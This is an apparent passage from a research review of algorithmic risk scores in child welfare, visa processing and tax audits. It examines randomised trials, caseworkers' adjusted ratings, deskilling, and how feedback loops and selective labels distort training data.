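The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after the first referral. Their harm index combines six kinds of visit: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance exposure, intentional injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Without a score | Estimated effect of the score | 95% confidence interval |
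|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 | −0.071 to 0.003 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 | −0.153 to 0.015 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −0.002 | −0.009 to 0.005 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.5 to −0.3 points |

Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, with an interval from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29 percent fall. Its main estimates used only children referred in the first year, a restriction the researchers had not planned in advance.

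The researchers had planned to study the six kinds of visit, but not to combine them in this index or to single out the worst 1 percent. They added the most impressive row in the table later, so it deserves less weight than its small error suggests. However, all six kinds of visit became less common, and most other ways of combining them gave similar results. For 11 percent of the children assigned a score, workers tried to look it up but the system was down. These children fared about as well as those without a score, as would be expected if seeing the score made the difference.

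The hospital data have an advantage over the agency's own records because they cover children whom nobody investigated. The trial found no clear change in repeat referrals or removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

### Effects by race and income

When teams had no score, children from several disadvantaged groups had worse outcomes than other children. The estimates suggest that the score narrowed these gaps, but none of the changes is statistically significant. These results come from the earlier version of the paper and cover the 3,431 children referred in the first year.

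| Group | Children in the group | Gap in harm index without a score | Change in the gap with a score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 142 | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.97 to 0.51 |
| Hispanic | 630 | 0.22 | −0.18 | −0.42 to 0.06 |
| Receiving food stamps | 2,207 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.03 |

Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant joint test of the changes in these gaps. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that result because a statistical command handled the comparison incorrectly.

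The score may also have changed which Black children the county investigated. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, according to the paper. With it, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may contain as few as 23. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 points relative to the rate for other children, with an interval from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 8.

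### Different families, same number of visits

Teams with a score did not investigate more children overall, or more children with high scores, than teams without one. In both arms of the trial, teams investigated high and low scorers at about the same rate. Although the score predicts later harm, what the caller reports often determines whether the county investigates. State law requires the county to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's history, and bars it from investigating allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect. The county had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so investigating them again might have added little.

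The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Among children whom teams screened out, the index of later harm was 0.060 lower when the team had a score (interval −0.125 to 0.005). Since nobody investigated these children in either arm, Grimon and Mills infer that teams with a score were closing safer cases. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited after a team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when the team had not.

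Better screening could explain the whole improvement only if investigations were very effective. Screened-out children make up 70 percent of the sample, so a fall of 0.060 in their harm index lowers the overall average by 0.042. If teams screened out safer children, they must have investigated riskier ones, and the index for investigated children would have risen by 0.14 without any benefit from the visits. The overall average fell by 0.050, so the index for investigated children must have fallen slightly too. Under this explanation, the visits must have prevented all the extra harm and a little more. That is possible, but a smaller true effect would be easier to explain, and the intervals allow for one.

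The researchers think the score gave teams more time to consider what was new in the call, because it summarised a long case history that someone on the team usually had to piece together. Their evidence is a set of discussion notes, in which teams with a score mentioned siblings or custody in about 63 percent of cases, up from 59 percent, and used words about time in 69 percent, up from 65 percent. However, the list of time words includes "prior" and "past" as well as "new" and "current", so the increase in time words may reflect more talk about history rather than more attention to the current allegation.

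The improvement was concentrated among the half of children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, which fits the explanation better. These children also had more harm to prevent. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out a simpler effect: seeing any number on the screen may remind a team to think about the family's history.

### A loop without deference

The Larimer results are some evidence against one kind of feedback loop, in which high scores lead to more investigations and so to extra records about people with high scores. In Allegheny, by contrast, software defaults pushed decisions towards the score.

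The score can still change the training data. Suppose an analyst trains a model on investigated children to predict whether an investigator will find an injury. The analyst would estimate an average risk of 6 percent from cases that teams judged without a score and 11 percent from cases they judged with one. Random assignment made the two sets of families alike at the start, so most of the difference comes from which families the teams chose to visit. Neither figure is the risk for all referred families.

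Such an error may not grow. If teams do not investigate more families when scores rise, the higher estimate has little effect on the next round of decisions, and the amplification factor is close to zero. But as long as teams use the score to choose among similar families, each new batch of records contains the same distortion. Measuring how closely staff follow a score is therefore not enough to rule out a feedback loop.

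The model predicts removals from the home, not injuries, and the trial could not establish whether removals changed. The model's developers trained it on about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, well before the trial, so its scores had not affected the removals recorded in its training data.

### The score acting alone

The county could not test full automation because a high score is not a legal ground for an investigation. Grimon and Mills instead simulated it using the children whose teams did not see a score. They assumed that the county investigated only the 30 percent of these children with the highest scores.

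Where this rule matched the team's decision, the researchers could use the child's real outcome. If the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left out, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, an assumption that favours the score. If the rule would have added a visit, they tried a range of values for how much harm a visit prevents.

Under realistic values, children did slightly better with teams that had the score than under the rule. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison had resolved uncertainties in the rule's favor. Following the rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score investigated. As in Allegheny, automation would have made some gaps wider than they were under staff decisions.

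Some children who scored 20 were screened out. Those screened out by teams without the score later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with only 0.1 for those screened out by teams with it. The difference is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it suggests that requiring an investigation at or above a threshold score would have caught vulnerable children whom teams without the score missed, and would have caught fewer where teams had the score.

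### Douglas County's trial

Douglas County also ran a trial of a similar tool, and Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025. The team that had the tool on a given day was chosen at random, so a family could go to a team with the tool after one referral and a team without it after the next. If the chance was even each time, three quarters of families would have had a score at least once after two referrals, and seven eighths after three. This has little effect on comparisons of the immediate decisions about referrals, but it makes it hard to compare what happened to families over the following year.

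*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers with the tool in the trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, with no matching change for low-risk ones. This may mean that they worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. Discussions also became slightly shorter. Because of pandemic disruption and the method of randomisation, the trial could not detect effects on children.

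The increase for high scorers could start an ordinary feedback loop, although a small one. The first model's training data could not contain such feedback, because its developers used only records from the Denver area outside Douglas County. The county has since updated the tool, but it is not known which records the update used.

### What the teams said to each other

The transcript study comes from the same county, which filmed its screening meetings soon after it began using the tool. The researchers had verbatim transcripts of 41 usable recordings, covering discussions of 207 referrals. Only some teams could see a score, and those teams were supposed to discuss the case and reach an initial view before looking at it.

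Workers mostly treated the score as a check on that view. When the score matched it, they said so and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned a matching score. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and an 8 didn't help a team that was already unsure. The screen also showed the chance of removal that went with each score, but nobody discussed it.

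When workers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old records and could not account for recent events or details in the call. These criticisms were partly right, since the model had no information about the current allegation. But some workers admitted they had not read the training materials, and teams often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, even though the model did not use criminal records.

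Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of possible physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and contacted colleagues who already had an open referral about the child. Many of the 207 discussions did not include a score, so the rate of change among those that did is higher than two in 207.

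The researchers also found no association between scores and decisions, which they take as support for their reading. This support is weak because the estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point rise in the score could have lowered or raised the odds of an investigation by more than half. Larimer's data show another problem with this test. The investigation rate there was also unrelated to the score, yet teams with a score apparently chose different families than teams without one.

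Workers knew that researchers were filming them, and the recordings were made when the tool was new. Workers may later have become more trusting or more dismissive of the tool. The transcripts are good evidence against automation bias in those first months, but they do not show whether workers' own judgment improved or declined.

### Can the two findings both be right?

If Larimer's teams had changed their minds as rarely as the filmed teams, the score would have been unlikely to produce the hospital result. Suppose half the filmed discussions included a score, which would mean that a high score changed about 2 percent of decisions. Larimer's teams had access to a score for roughly 1,550 referrals, and 2 percent of those is 31 referrals, involving about 50 children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 percent of the harm index. For that to happen,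 nearly half of the changed decisions would have had to keep a child out of that group.

The most plausible explanation for the difference between the Larimer and Douglas results is the point at which teams saw the score. In Larimer, a worker looked up the score after reading the caller's account aloud, and then the team deliberated. The score could therefore influence which questions people asked without anyone having to reverse a decision. In Douglas, the team saw the score after forming a view, so it could matter mainly by overturning that view, which people tend to resist.

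Timing does not explain all the differences between the two counties. Douglas workers found the score least helpful when a case was ambiguous and the score fell in the middle, whereas in Larimer the benefits appeared mainly in uncertain cases and were not limited to children with extreme scores. The counties also used different models, at different times and with different staff. The hospital result could be partly due to chance, because the interval for the main index comes close to zero.

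The results cannot yet be fully reconciled. Transcripts of Larimer's meetings would show whether discussions differed when the team had a score. Researchers could also run a trial that varies only whether the team sees the score before or after it deliberates, and measure hospital outcomes for both groups.

### Scores that reach investigators

Both Colorado tools affect which families get a visit. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined tools that agencies use during an investigation, when staff decide whether to confirm maltreatment. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after agencies adopted the tools, in 121 counties across eight states.

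Confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1 percent overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children and among children at relatively low risk, rose among poor and high-risk children, and showed no significant change among white children. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again later. Effects varied between counties, so results from one trial may not hold in another county. Because counties did not adopt the tools at random, other reforms could account for part of the change.

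These tools are more exposed to feedback than Larimer's. The most common one, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, predicts whether a child will have another maltreatment finding within 12 months. If the estimated risk is above 50 percent, a caseworker usually reviews the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviews it again. People who know about the flag therefore help decide whether to confirm maltreatment, which is the outcome the tool predicts. This feedback could explain the rise in confirmations among high-risk children, but so could better detection of real maltreatment.

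A randomised trial in Northampton County found a similar pattern for a more serious decision, foster placement. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. These children also received more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment referrals fell, so the decisions may have been good. But if an analyst used foster placements as the label for a new model, some of the positive cases would exist only because a supervisor had seen a high score.

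### Withholding scores at random

If a county hides the score from staff in randomly chosen cases, an analyst can fit the same model separately to the cases where staff saw the score and the cases where they did not. If a group's predicted risk is 23 percent in the first set and 20 percent in the second, seeing the score added about 3 points, apart from chance. This comparison isolates the score's effect on the next model, whereas comparing earlier and later years would also pick up any changes in laws, staff or reporting.

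The choice of what to randomise determines what an analyst can learn.

| What chance decides | Decision made without the score? | Family's later file free of the score's influence? | Outcomes for families whom staff would not visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by team and day, as in Douglas | Yes | Often not, after another call | No |
| Access by household, as in Larimer | Yes | Mostly, while the trial lasts | No |
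| Which families to investigate | Yes | Not unless the score is also withheld later | Yes |

Under Larimer's method, some households are never scored during the trial, so no score can prompt a visit that adds a finding to their records. This protects both the inputs and the labels from the score's effects.

Selective labels remain in both Colorado designs because workers still choose whom to investigate. Suppose that, of 1,000 referrals without a score, a county investigates 300 and removes a child in 60. The removal rate among investigated families is 20 percent. If the county had investigated all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the other 700 had ended in removal, to 76 percent, if all of them had. Hiding the score does not narrow that range. To narrow it, the county would have to investigate some families at random, as some tax agencies do for part of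 their audits. This would be harder to justify than hiding a score because an investigation can frighten a family.

Hospital records offer another way around the problem, although an investigation may have prevented the injury that the model is trying to predict.

Some agencies have comparison cases by accident, because a technical constraint leaves some decisions without a score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used such unscored screening decisions from a large US county in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Both Colorado counties had similar gaps, because calls that came in after about 5 pm could reach a team before the system had scored them. Evening calls may concern different emergencies from daytime ones, so comparisons based on these gaps need more checking than those where scores are withheld at random.

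There are also few comparison cases. Larimer's control group had 2,098 children, and only 2 to 4 percent of the children in the trial were removed from home, so the control group had at most about 80 removals. That may be enough to roughly check an existing model, but not to build a new one with several hundred inputs.

The scores may also have affected decisions in cases judged without them, because the same workers judged both groups and, like the judges in Dane County, could have applied what they learned from the scores to every family. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in the first three quarters of the sample and none in the last, for which the hospital records covered only a few months. These results show no clear sign of such learning, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

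A county that kept hiding some scores for years could also check for deskilling by tracking whether workers' unaided decisions led to more hospital visits over time. Regular cases without a score might also keep workers in practice. But some families would go without a tool that may protect children, and they would lose the most where the score works best. Larimer made the score available for all families when its trial ended, so it stopped adding new comparison cases.

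## Caseworkers whose records feed the scores

The models in Allegheny and Colorado mainly use records the agency already holds. Other child welfare tools use a form on which a caseworker rates factors such as a parent's stress or a child's behaviour. A worker who disagrees with the result of such a tool can change an answer instead of overriding the result. Analysts can count overrides but cannot easily spot changed answers.

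### Risk forms in Queensland

The Australian state of Queensland introduced eight decision tools in 2005 under the name Structured Decision Making. One of them, the Family Risk Evaluation, scores families on features associated with further child protection involvement in past cases. The total puts the child in a risk category, which comes with a recommendation on whether to intervene.

Gillingham (2009) found that practitioners did not use this form to help them decide. They saw it as "just another form to fill in", and it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them. *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (Gillingham and Humphreys, 2009), an ethnographic study of four of the tools, similarly found that staff were not using them as the designers had intended.

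A scoring form can affect the data even when workers don't use it to make decisions. Suppose a worker decides after a home visit that a family needs supervision, then fills in the form with answers that support the decision. The score hasn't influenced the decision, so there is no feedback loop at that point. But an analyst who compares many such forms with the agency's decisions will find close agreement, and may conclude that the listed factors predict which families need help. A model trained on the forms would learn which answers workers give to justify an intervention.

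Such answers may take a long time to affect the weights. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, say that analysts periodically refine the form with local data, but Haim and Vaithianathan say that many states and counties use the same weights without checking them locally.

### Pay and placement in Wisconsin

The fullest account of why workers change entries comes from a private agency in Wisconsin that manages foster care cases for the state. Caseworkers there must complete the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which has 104 items. Its designers meant it for sharing information about a child. The state also uses the ratings to calculate which mental health services and which of five levels of foster home the child needs, and how much to pay the foster parents. Saxena and Guha report that workers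 complete the assessment within 30 days of a child entering care or moving, and then every six months, using information from the foster parents.

Foster parents supply information for the score and are paid more when it shows higher needs, so they gain from a worse report. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded it for the next. Caseworkers had their own reasons to agree, since good foster homes were scarce, another move could harm the child, and staff considered the usual rate too low. When a child does well in a good foster home, the score falls and so does the foster parents' pay, unless the caseworker keeps the ratings high.

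Staff also changed ratings for reasons unrelated to pay. When the tool recommended a residential centre that had no free places, staff altered the ratings to match a home that would take the child. In another case, staff raised a child's ratings before the holidays because the child had a mental health crisis every year at that time and CANS covers only the past 30 days. The raised ratings were an inaccurate record of the past month but probably a better forecast than accurate ratings would have been.

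*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier fieldwork in the same system. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees complained that the tool left no room for discretion. Fourteen said that completing it properly meant interviewing several people, but that high caseloads meant workers could interview only the foster parents. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' annual reviews depended partly on submitting the forms on time, which rewards speed more than accuracy. Half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned how to adjust the scores from colleagues and through experience. The two papers list interviewees with matching jobs and years of experience, so the papers are probably not independent evidence.

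Incentives can also push ratings down. Saxena and Guha cite a study of CANS in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs. The therapists earned money by treating those needs, while caseworkers had to arrange more appointments for each one. An agency's data could therefore change when different people fill in the form, even for the same children.

Saxena and Guha count these adjustments as part of the staff's repair work. A program director at the agency rejected the word "gaming" and said that staff interpret and bend all policy to make it work for people. The repairs also cause problems. Data specialists described cases in which payments kept rising, and some children went to therapy they did not need. Staff must enter everything in the state's database but cannot download their own cases to study and improve their practice.

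### From an adjusted rating to a later prediction

No one is known to have traced an altered CANS rating into a retrained model. The state uses another algorithm to estimate the risk that a child will re-enter the system, but Saxena and Guha do not list its inputs. A hypothetical case shows what could happen if those inputs included ratings like these.

A caseworker rates a boy's needs as moderate, learns that his foster parents won't keep him at the moderate rate of pay, and changes the rating to high. The tool raises the payment and recommends weekly therapy. His file now contains a high rating and a course of therapy, and each seems to confirm the other. After he returns to his mother, a model that counts either the rating or the therapy as a sign of risk will give the family a higher score than it would have if the rating had stayed moderate.

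The change also affects predictions for other children. Suppose 30 of 100 children with high needs would return to care after going home, as would 10 of 100 children with moderate needs. Workers change half of the moderate ratings to high.

| Rating in the records | Children | Returned to care | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, if all ratings are accurate | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| High, after the changes | 150 | 35 | 23% |
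| Moderate, if all ratings are accurate | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Moderate, after the changes | 50 | 5 | 10% |

A model trained on the altered records would predict a 23 percent risk for every child with a high rating. That is about 7 percentage points too low for the children with high needs and 13 points too high for the children whose ratings were changed. If the extra money and therapy also helped the second group to stay at home, the model would predict an even lower risk for a high rating.

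Whether the error grows depends on what workers do next. If the state reserved extra help for children with a predicted risk above 25 percent, children with high needs would lose that help, and workers might exaggerate other answers to get it back. That would make the next model's data even less reliable. If workers instead kept changing the same share of ratings, retraining would repeat the error without enlarging it.

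### Testing the ratings

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) checks caseworkers' forms against what the same workers wrote about the cases, using 2,000 cases from Washington State. More than 30 states have adopted the form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and developers have built its data into more complex algorithms.

The forms and notes often disagreed. The form showed no risk 31.5 percent of the time when the notes described an unsafe home, and 27.2 percent of the time when they described economic hardship. But when the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the form showed at least moderate risk 45 percent of the time. Some disagreements may be reasonable. For example, a worker may record serious abuse on the form and then explain in the notes that the other parent is now keeping the child safe.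 A model trained only on the form would lack that explanation.

The researchers also looked for the items that best predicted the overall risk rating. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest positive effect: each point towards higher risk multiplied the odds by 1.52. This item describes how a parent responds to the caseworker, and a parent may be uncooperative because the worker handled the visit badly. The overall rating was also a caseworker's judgment, so the result suggests that a worker's impression of a parent affects the whole form. It does not establish that uncooperative parents are more likely to harm their children later.

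In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether assessments could predict if children went back to their birth parents, an outcome outside the form. They used records of 277 families from a Midwestern agency. Parents had completed one assessment and caseworkers another, and the researchers used software to sort the case notes into 19 topics. The table shows results for one type of model, a random forest, with counts calculated from the published rates.

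| Data used | Families in the test | Not reunified | Of these, correctly predicted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting reunification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' assessment | 44 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| Caseworkers' assessment | 67 | 11 | 1 | 81% | 84% |
| Both assessments | 40 | 7 | 0 | 83% | 83% |
| Topics in case notes | 84 | 14 | 5 | 70% | 83% |

An accuracy of 86 percent is no better than that of a rule that always predicted reunification. The apparent usefulness of the case notes could easily be due to chance. The model predicted that 21 of the 84 families would not be reunified, and these included five of the 14 that were not. Picking 21 families at random would have found 3.5 of the 14 on average.

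These tests are too small to prove that the assessments contain no useful information. Moon and colleagues suggest one reason the assessments might contain little. The parents wanted their children back, the caseworkers' job was to help them, and both may have given ratings that supported that goal. The researchers extend their doubts to Allegheny's tool, but that model relies much more on agency records, and its developers tested it on far more cases.

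Jenkins and Tilbury used a larger sample of 17,851 Queensland children whom the state investigated in 2018. They checked whether the Family Risk Evaluation had identified the children who were investigated again within 12 months.

| Share that the form classified as high risk | Indigenous children | Non-Indigenous children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated again | 61% | 41% |
| Not investigated again | 48.9% | 31.7% |

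Picking children at random would give the same percentage in both rows, so the form did better than chance by about 12 points for Indigenous children and 9 for the others. It wrongly classified many more Indigenous children as high risk, and most of its items predicted whether a child was Indigenous better than whether the child would be investigated again. Workers could override the recommendation, but their decisions did not correct the imbalance.

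As with the removals used to judge decisions in Allegheny, a correct high rating would look like an error if the help a family received worked. Watching highly rated families more closely could have the opposite effect, making the form look more accurate than it was.

### What is known about deskilling

Most claims that these tools weaken judgment rest on interviews and observation. Gillingham and Humphreys concluded that Queensland's tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. In *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), Gillingham argued that the tools might impair the professional development of new practitioners, and asked in the subtitle whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". A form sets in advance which facts matter, so a novice who learns the job through it may become quick at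 filling it in without learning to recognise a family it does not fit. But fieldwork of this kind can't show how the same novices would have developed without the forms.

Workers at the Wisconsin agency said a different tool, 7ei, had the opposite effect. A team uses it to score seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and past trauma, and to plan what to do. Saxena and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 people they interviewed in Wisconsin believed it helped build expertise. The tool does not predict an outcome or set a payment. Managers decided against combining the seven scores into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate it.

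New caseworkers use 7ei in meetings with experienced colleagues, and the agency also provides training and specialist supervision. The benefit may come more from those arrangements than from the scores. In Saxena and Guha's published list, only two of the 20 interviewees had less than five years' experience, so the interviews provide little evidence of how new caseworkers themselves experience the tool. Breckon and Hay, in a paper published by the British innovation charity Nesta, argue that the fear of deskilling is misplaced because research-based tools and professional judgment can support each other. That is a reasonable aim, but they did not measure whether tools and judgment do so in practice.

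Comparing cohorts is more informative than asking people, but differences in experience can confound the comparison. Allegheny's newer screeners followed the score more closely, and they also had less experience of any kind.

No child welfare agency is known to have published a direct test of the kind that Wang and Baiocchi propose, in which former users work without the tool, although several have had the chance to run one. In *Proactive Statement No. 2*, written for a Queensland inquiry, the official Van Houdt says that a review begun in 2021 recommended replacing the state's three risk assessment tools with practice guidance. The state retired two more tools in April 2025 and still uses three. Oregon dropped a screening algorithm inspired by Allegheny's, but PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reported that Structured Decision Making would replace it,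 so staff there moved from one tool to another.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county where a similar test might have been possible. Screening teams drew on the same pool of staff but could see a risk score only in the morning. If using the score had weakened unaided judgment, afternoon decisions might have worsened over time. The researchers did not test this and left the role of experience to future work. They did find that the score's effect on decisions faded while staff consulted it more often. Staff may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have looked at it and carried on as before. Even the fading is uncertain, because the researchers say unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon sessions throughout the study period.

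The closest measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres began using it, and in 22 percent of those done without AI afterwards.

### Turnover and the loss of earlier experience

Most case managers at the Wisconsin agency leave within two years. According to research that Saxena and Guha cite, that is about how long it takes to learn the job. Many of the ratings in an agency's database may therefore come from people who were still learning to make them.

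High turnover also reduces the number of staff who have worked without a tool. If an agency lost 30 percent of its staff every year, and everyone was equally likely to leave, 49 percent of those present when it adopted the tool would remain after two years and 17 percent after five. With turnover of 10 percent, 59 percent would remain after five years. Real agencies lose new staff fastest, so experienced staff would stay longer than these figures suggest. The supervisors whom Saxena and Guha interviewed had between 7 and 30 years' experience. Supervisors could still know how to work without the tool when few of the people who visit families do.

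When an outcome takes two years to arrive, many of the workers who made the original ratings will have left before an analyst can use those ratings. The analyst then cannot ask them why a child's needs rating rose every December or fell when a place opened in a group home. New workers may also copy a habit of adjusting scores without knowing the reason for it. The longer an agency waits to test for deskilling, the fewer people it will have for comparison.

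### Case notes drafted by software

Some social work agencies now use generative AI to transcribe visits and draft case notes. Researchers have also begun to train models on case notes. According to Moon and colleagues, Field and colleagues found that adding text to administrative records may reduce racial disparities in predictions of foster placement. If agencies adopt such models, a drafting error that a worker misses could become an input to a family's score.

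Even a low error rate could affect many families because each has so many notes. Moon and colleagues' original data set contained 12,576 notes on 471 families, or about 27 per family. Suppose drafting software wrongly mentioned a parent's drug use in one of every 100 notes, and workers did not catch the mistakes. If the errors were independent, about 24 percent of families with 27 notes would have at least one false mention, compared with 5 percent of families with five notes. A model that checks whether drug use appears anywhere in the file would overstate risk most for the families the agency sees most often. If higher scores led to more visits, the visits would produce more notes and more chances for error.

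These errors would differ from the adjustments in Wisconsin, where a caseworker usually knew that a rating was inaccurate and had a reason for it. A worker who approves a draft may not know it contains an error, and a colleague who reads it later may take it as the worker's own observation. An agency could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of approved notes against recordings of the visits. It could also mark the passages written by software so that analysts can exclude them when training a model.

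## A visa tool that learned from refusals and a tax agency that audits at random

The UK Home Office and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have both used software to sort large numbers of visa applications and tax returns by risk. The Home Office updated its visa tool with data from immigration enforcement and from the officers who used the tool. The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random, so it learns about people its scores did not flag.

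### Green, amber and red

UK Visas and Immigration, part of the Home Office, processed about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016. In 2015 it began to introduce the streaming tool, which used a series of yes/no questions to rate each application green, amber or red. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa.

The most detailed account of the visa tool is *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the government's independent borders inspector, Bolt (2017). A green rating meant low risk, usually with evidence that the applicant had kept to the rules before. A red rating meant high risk, with "a greater likelihood of refusal". That definition mixes two different outcomes, the applicant breaking visa conditions and an officer refusing the application.

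The table shows visit visa decisions in Croydon in January and February 2017, with the daily number that managers expected from each officer.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Red applications made up 27 percent of applications but nearly three quarters of refusals. The targets allow under six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one, based on a seven-hour shift. Officers also gave amber and red applications extra checks, such as verifying documents or phoning an employer. Closer checks turn up more reasons to refuse, which may explain part of the gap in refusal rates. The figures can't separate this effect from real differences between applicants, because officers knew the rating when they decided.

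Officers approved almost half of the visit applications the tool rated red, so they were not simply following its ratings. Among applications to settle in the UK, Croydon refused a smaller share of red ones (28 percent) than of amber ones (38 percent), though the inspector did not publish counts for these.

Going against a rating created work for managers, who had to review any decision to refuse a green application or approve a red one, but not decisions that matched the colour. Croydon's five managers faced more than 3,600 such reviews in two months. Bolt warned that this system ignored confirmation bias, an officer's tendency to favour evidence that agrees with the rating. Staff told inspectors they understood the rating was only a guide, but when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the ratings to justify them.

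The checks also largely missed green applications that officers wrongly approved, because no manager had to review those approvals.

The tool also affected who decided applications. The Home Office trained some administrative assistants to decide the lowest-risk ones, with less training in some tasks than full visa officers received. Croydon's managers had little time to give anyone feedback on their decisions. Skill could decline under these conditions, but the inspectors did not test whether it had.

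### How refusals could lead to more refusals

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged the tool in court. According to Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm*, they argued that the tool gave a fast lane to white people from favoured countries. They also alleged a feedback loop in which past refusals of people from a country worsened the ratings of later applicants from that country.

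Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa from each of two countries, and 200 in each group would break its conditions. Country A is rated red and country B green, for no good reason. Officers check A's applicants closely and refuse 90 percent of the 200 and 10 percent of the other 800. They check B's applicants quickly and refuse 40 percent of the 200 and 2 percent of the other 800.

| | Country A, rated red | Country B, rated green |
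|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 26% | 9.6% |
| Visitors who break the conditions, among those admitted | 2.7% | 13.3% |

If refusal rates determined the next year's ratings, A would stay red and B green. The error would persist without growing, because there is no rating worse than red. If the ratings depended on breaches by admitted visitors, the two countries would swap ratings, and might swap back a year later. Rambachan and Roth found the same reversal for biased police searches.

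Whether the alleged loop exists therefore depends on the tool's inputs. According to Bolt's chapter on the tool, it drew on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and staff updated it with intelligence and feedback from decision makers. In this example, breach data would counteract the loop unless enforcement officers also searched harder for people from country A. Feedback from decision makers could reinforce the loop, depending on what they reported. The chapter lists neither nationality nor past refusals as an input.

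| Step in the loop | Status |
|---|---|
| Ratings changed how long and how closely officers checked an application | Documented |
| Officers refused red visit applications more often | Documented, but not how much the rating itself contributed |
| Breach data, intelligence and officers' feedback changed the tool | Documented |
| Nationality affected the ratings | Alleged; the Home Office agreed to review its use |
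| Past refusals worsened later ratings | Alleged |

### The Home Office's reply

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the legal claim was that the tool discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010 and was irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020, before a hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, which it did from 7 August.

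The letter promised a redesign that would consider "unconscious bias and the use of nationality". That wording implies that nationality played some part in the ratings, but doesn't show how large a part. The Home Office's lawyers also said that the redesign did not mean the department accepted the allegations. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a promise to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020 and to assess the new system's effects on equality and data protection.

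The withdrawal ended the case before a court could examine how the tool worked. More than two years later, the Home Office was still using what it called an "interim workflow routing solution" for visit visas, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations*.

### Audits that no score selected

The IRS also has selective labels, because it learns how much tax a person failed to report only if it audits them. It selects most audits using rules, risk scores or an examiner's judgment.

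The National Research Program avoids this problem by auditing a random sample of individual tax returns, with examiners checking nearly every line. About 2 percent of the audited returns for tax year 2014 came from the program, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists updating the audit selection models among the program's three main uses. Analysts can fit a model to the errors found in the random audits, use it to score new returns and have examiners audit those with high scores. They can then train the next version on a new random sample instead of the results of those score-based audits. The current model's scores then don't affect which returns enter the training data, so a return scored too low for an ordinary audit can still be included with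 its true outcome.

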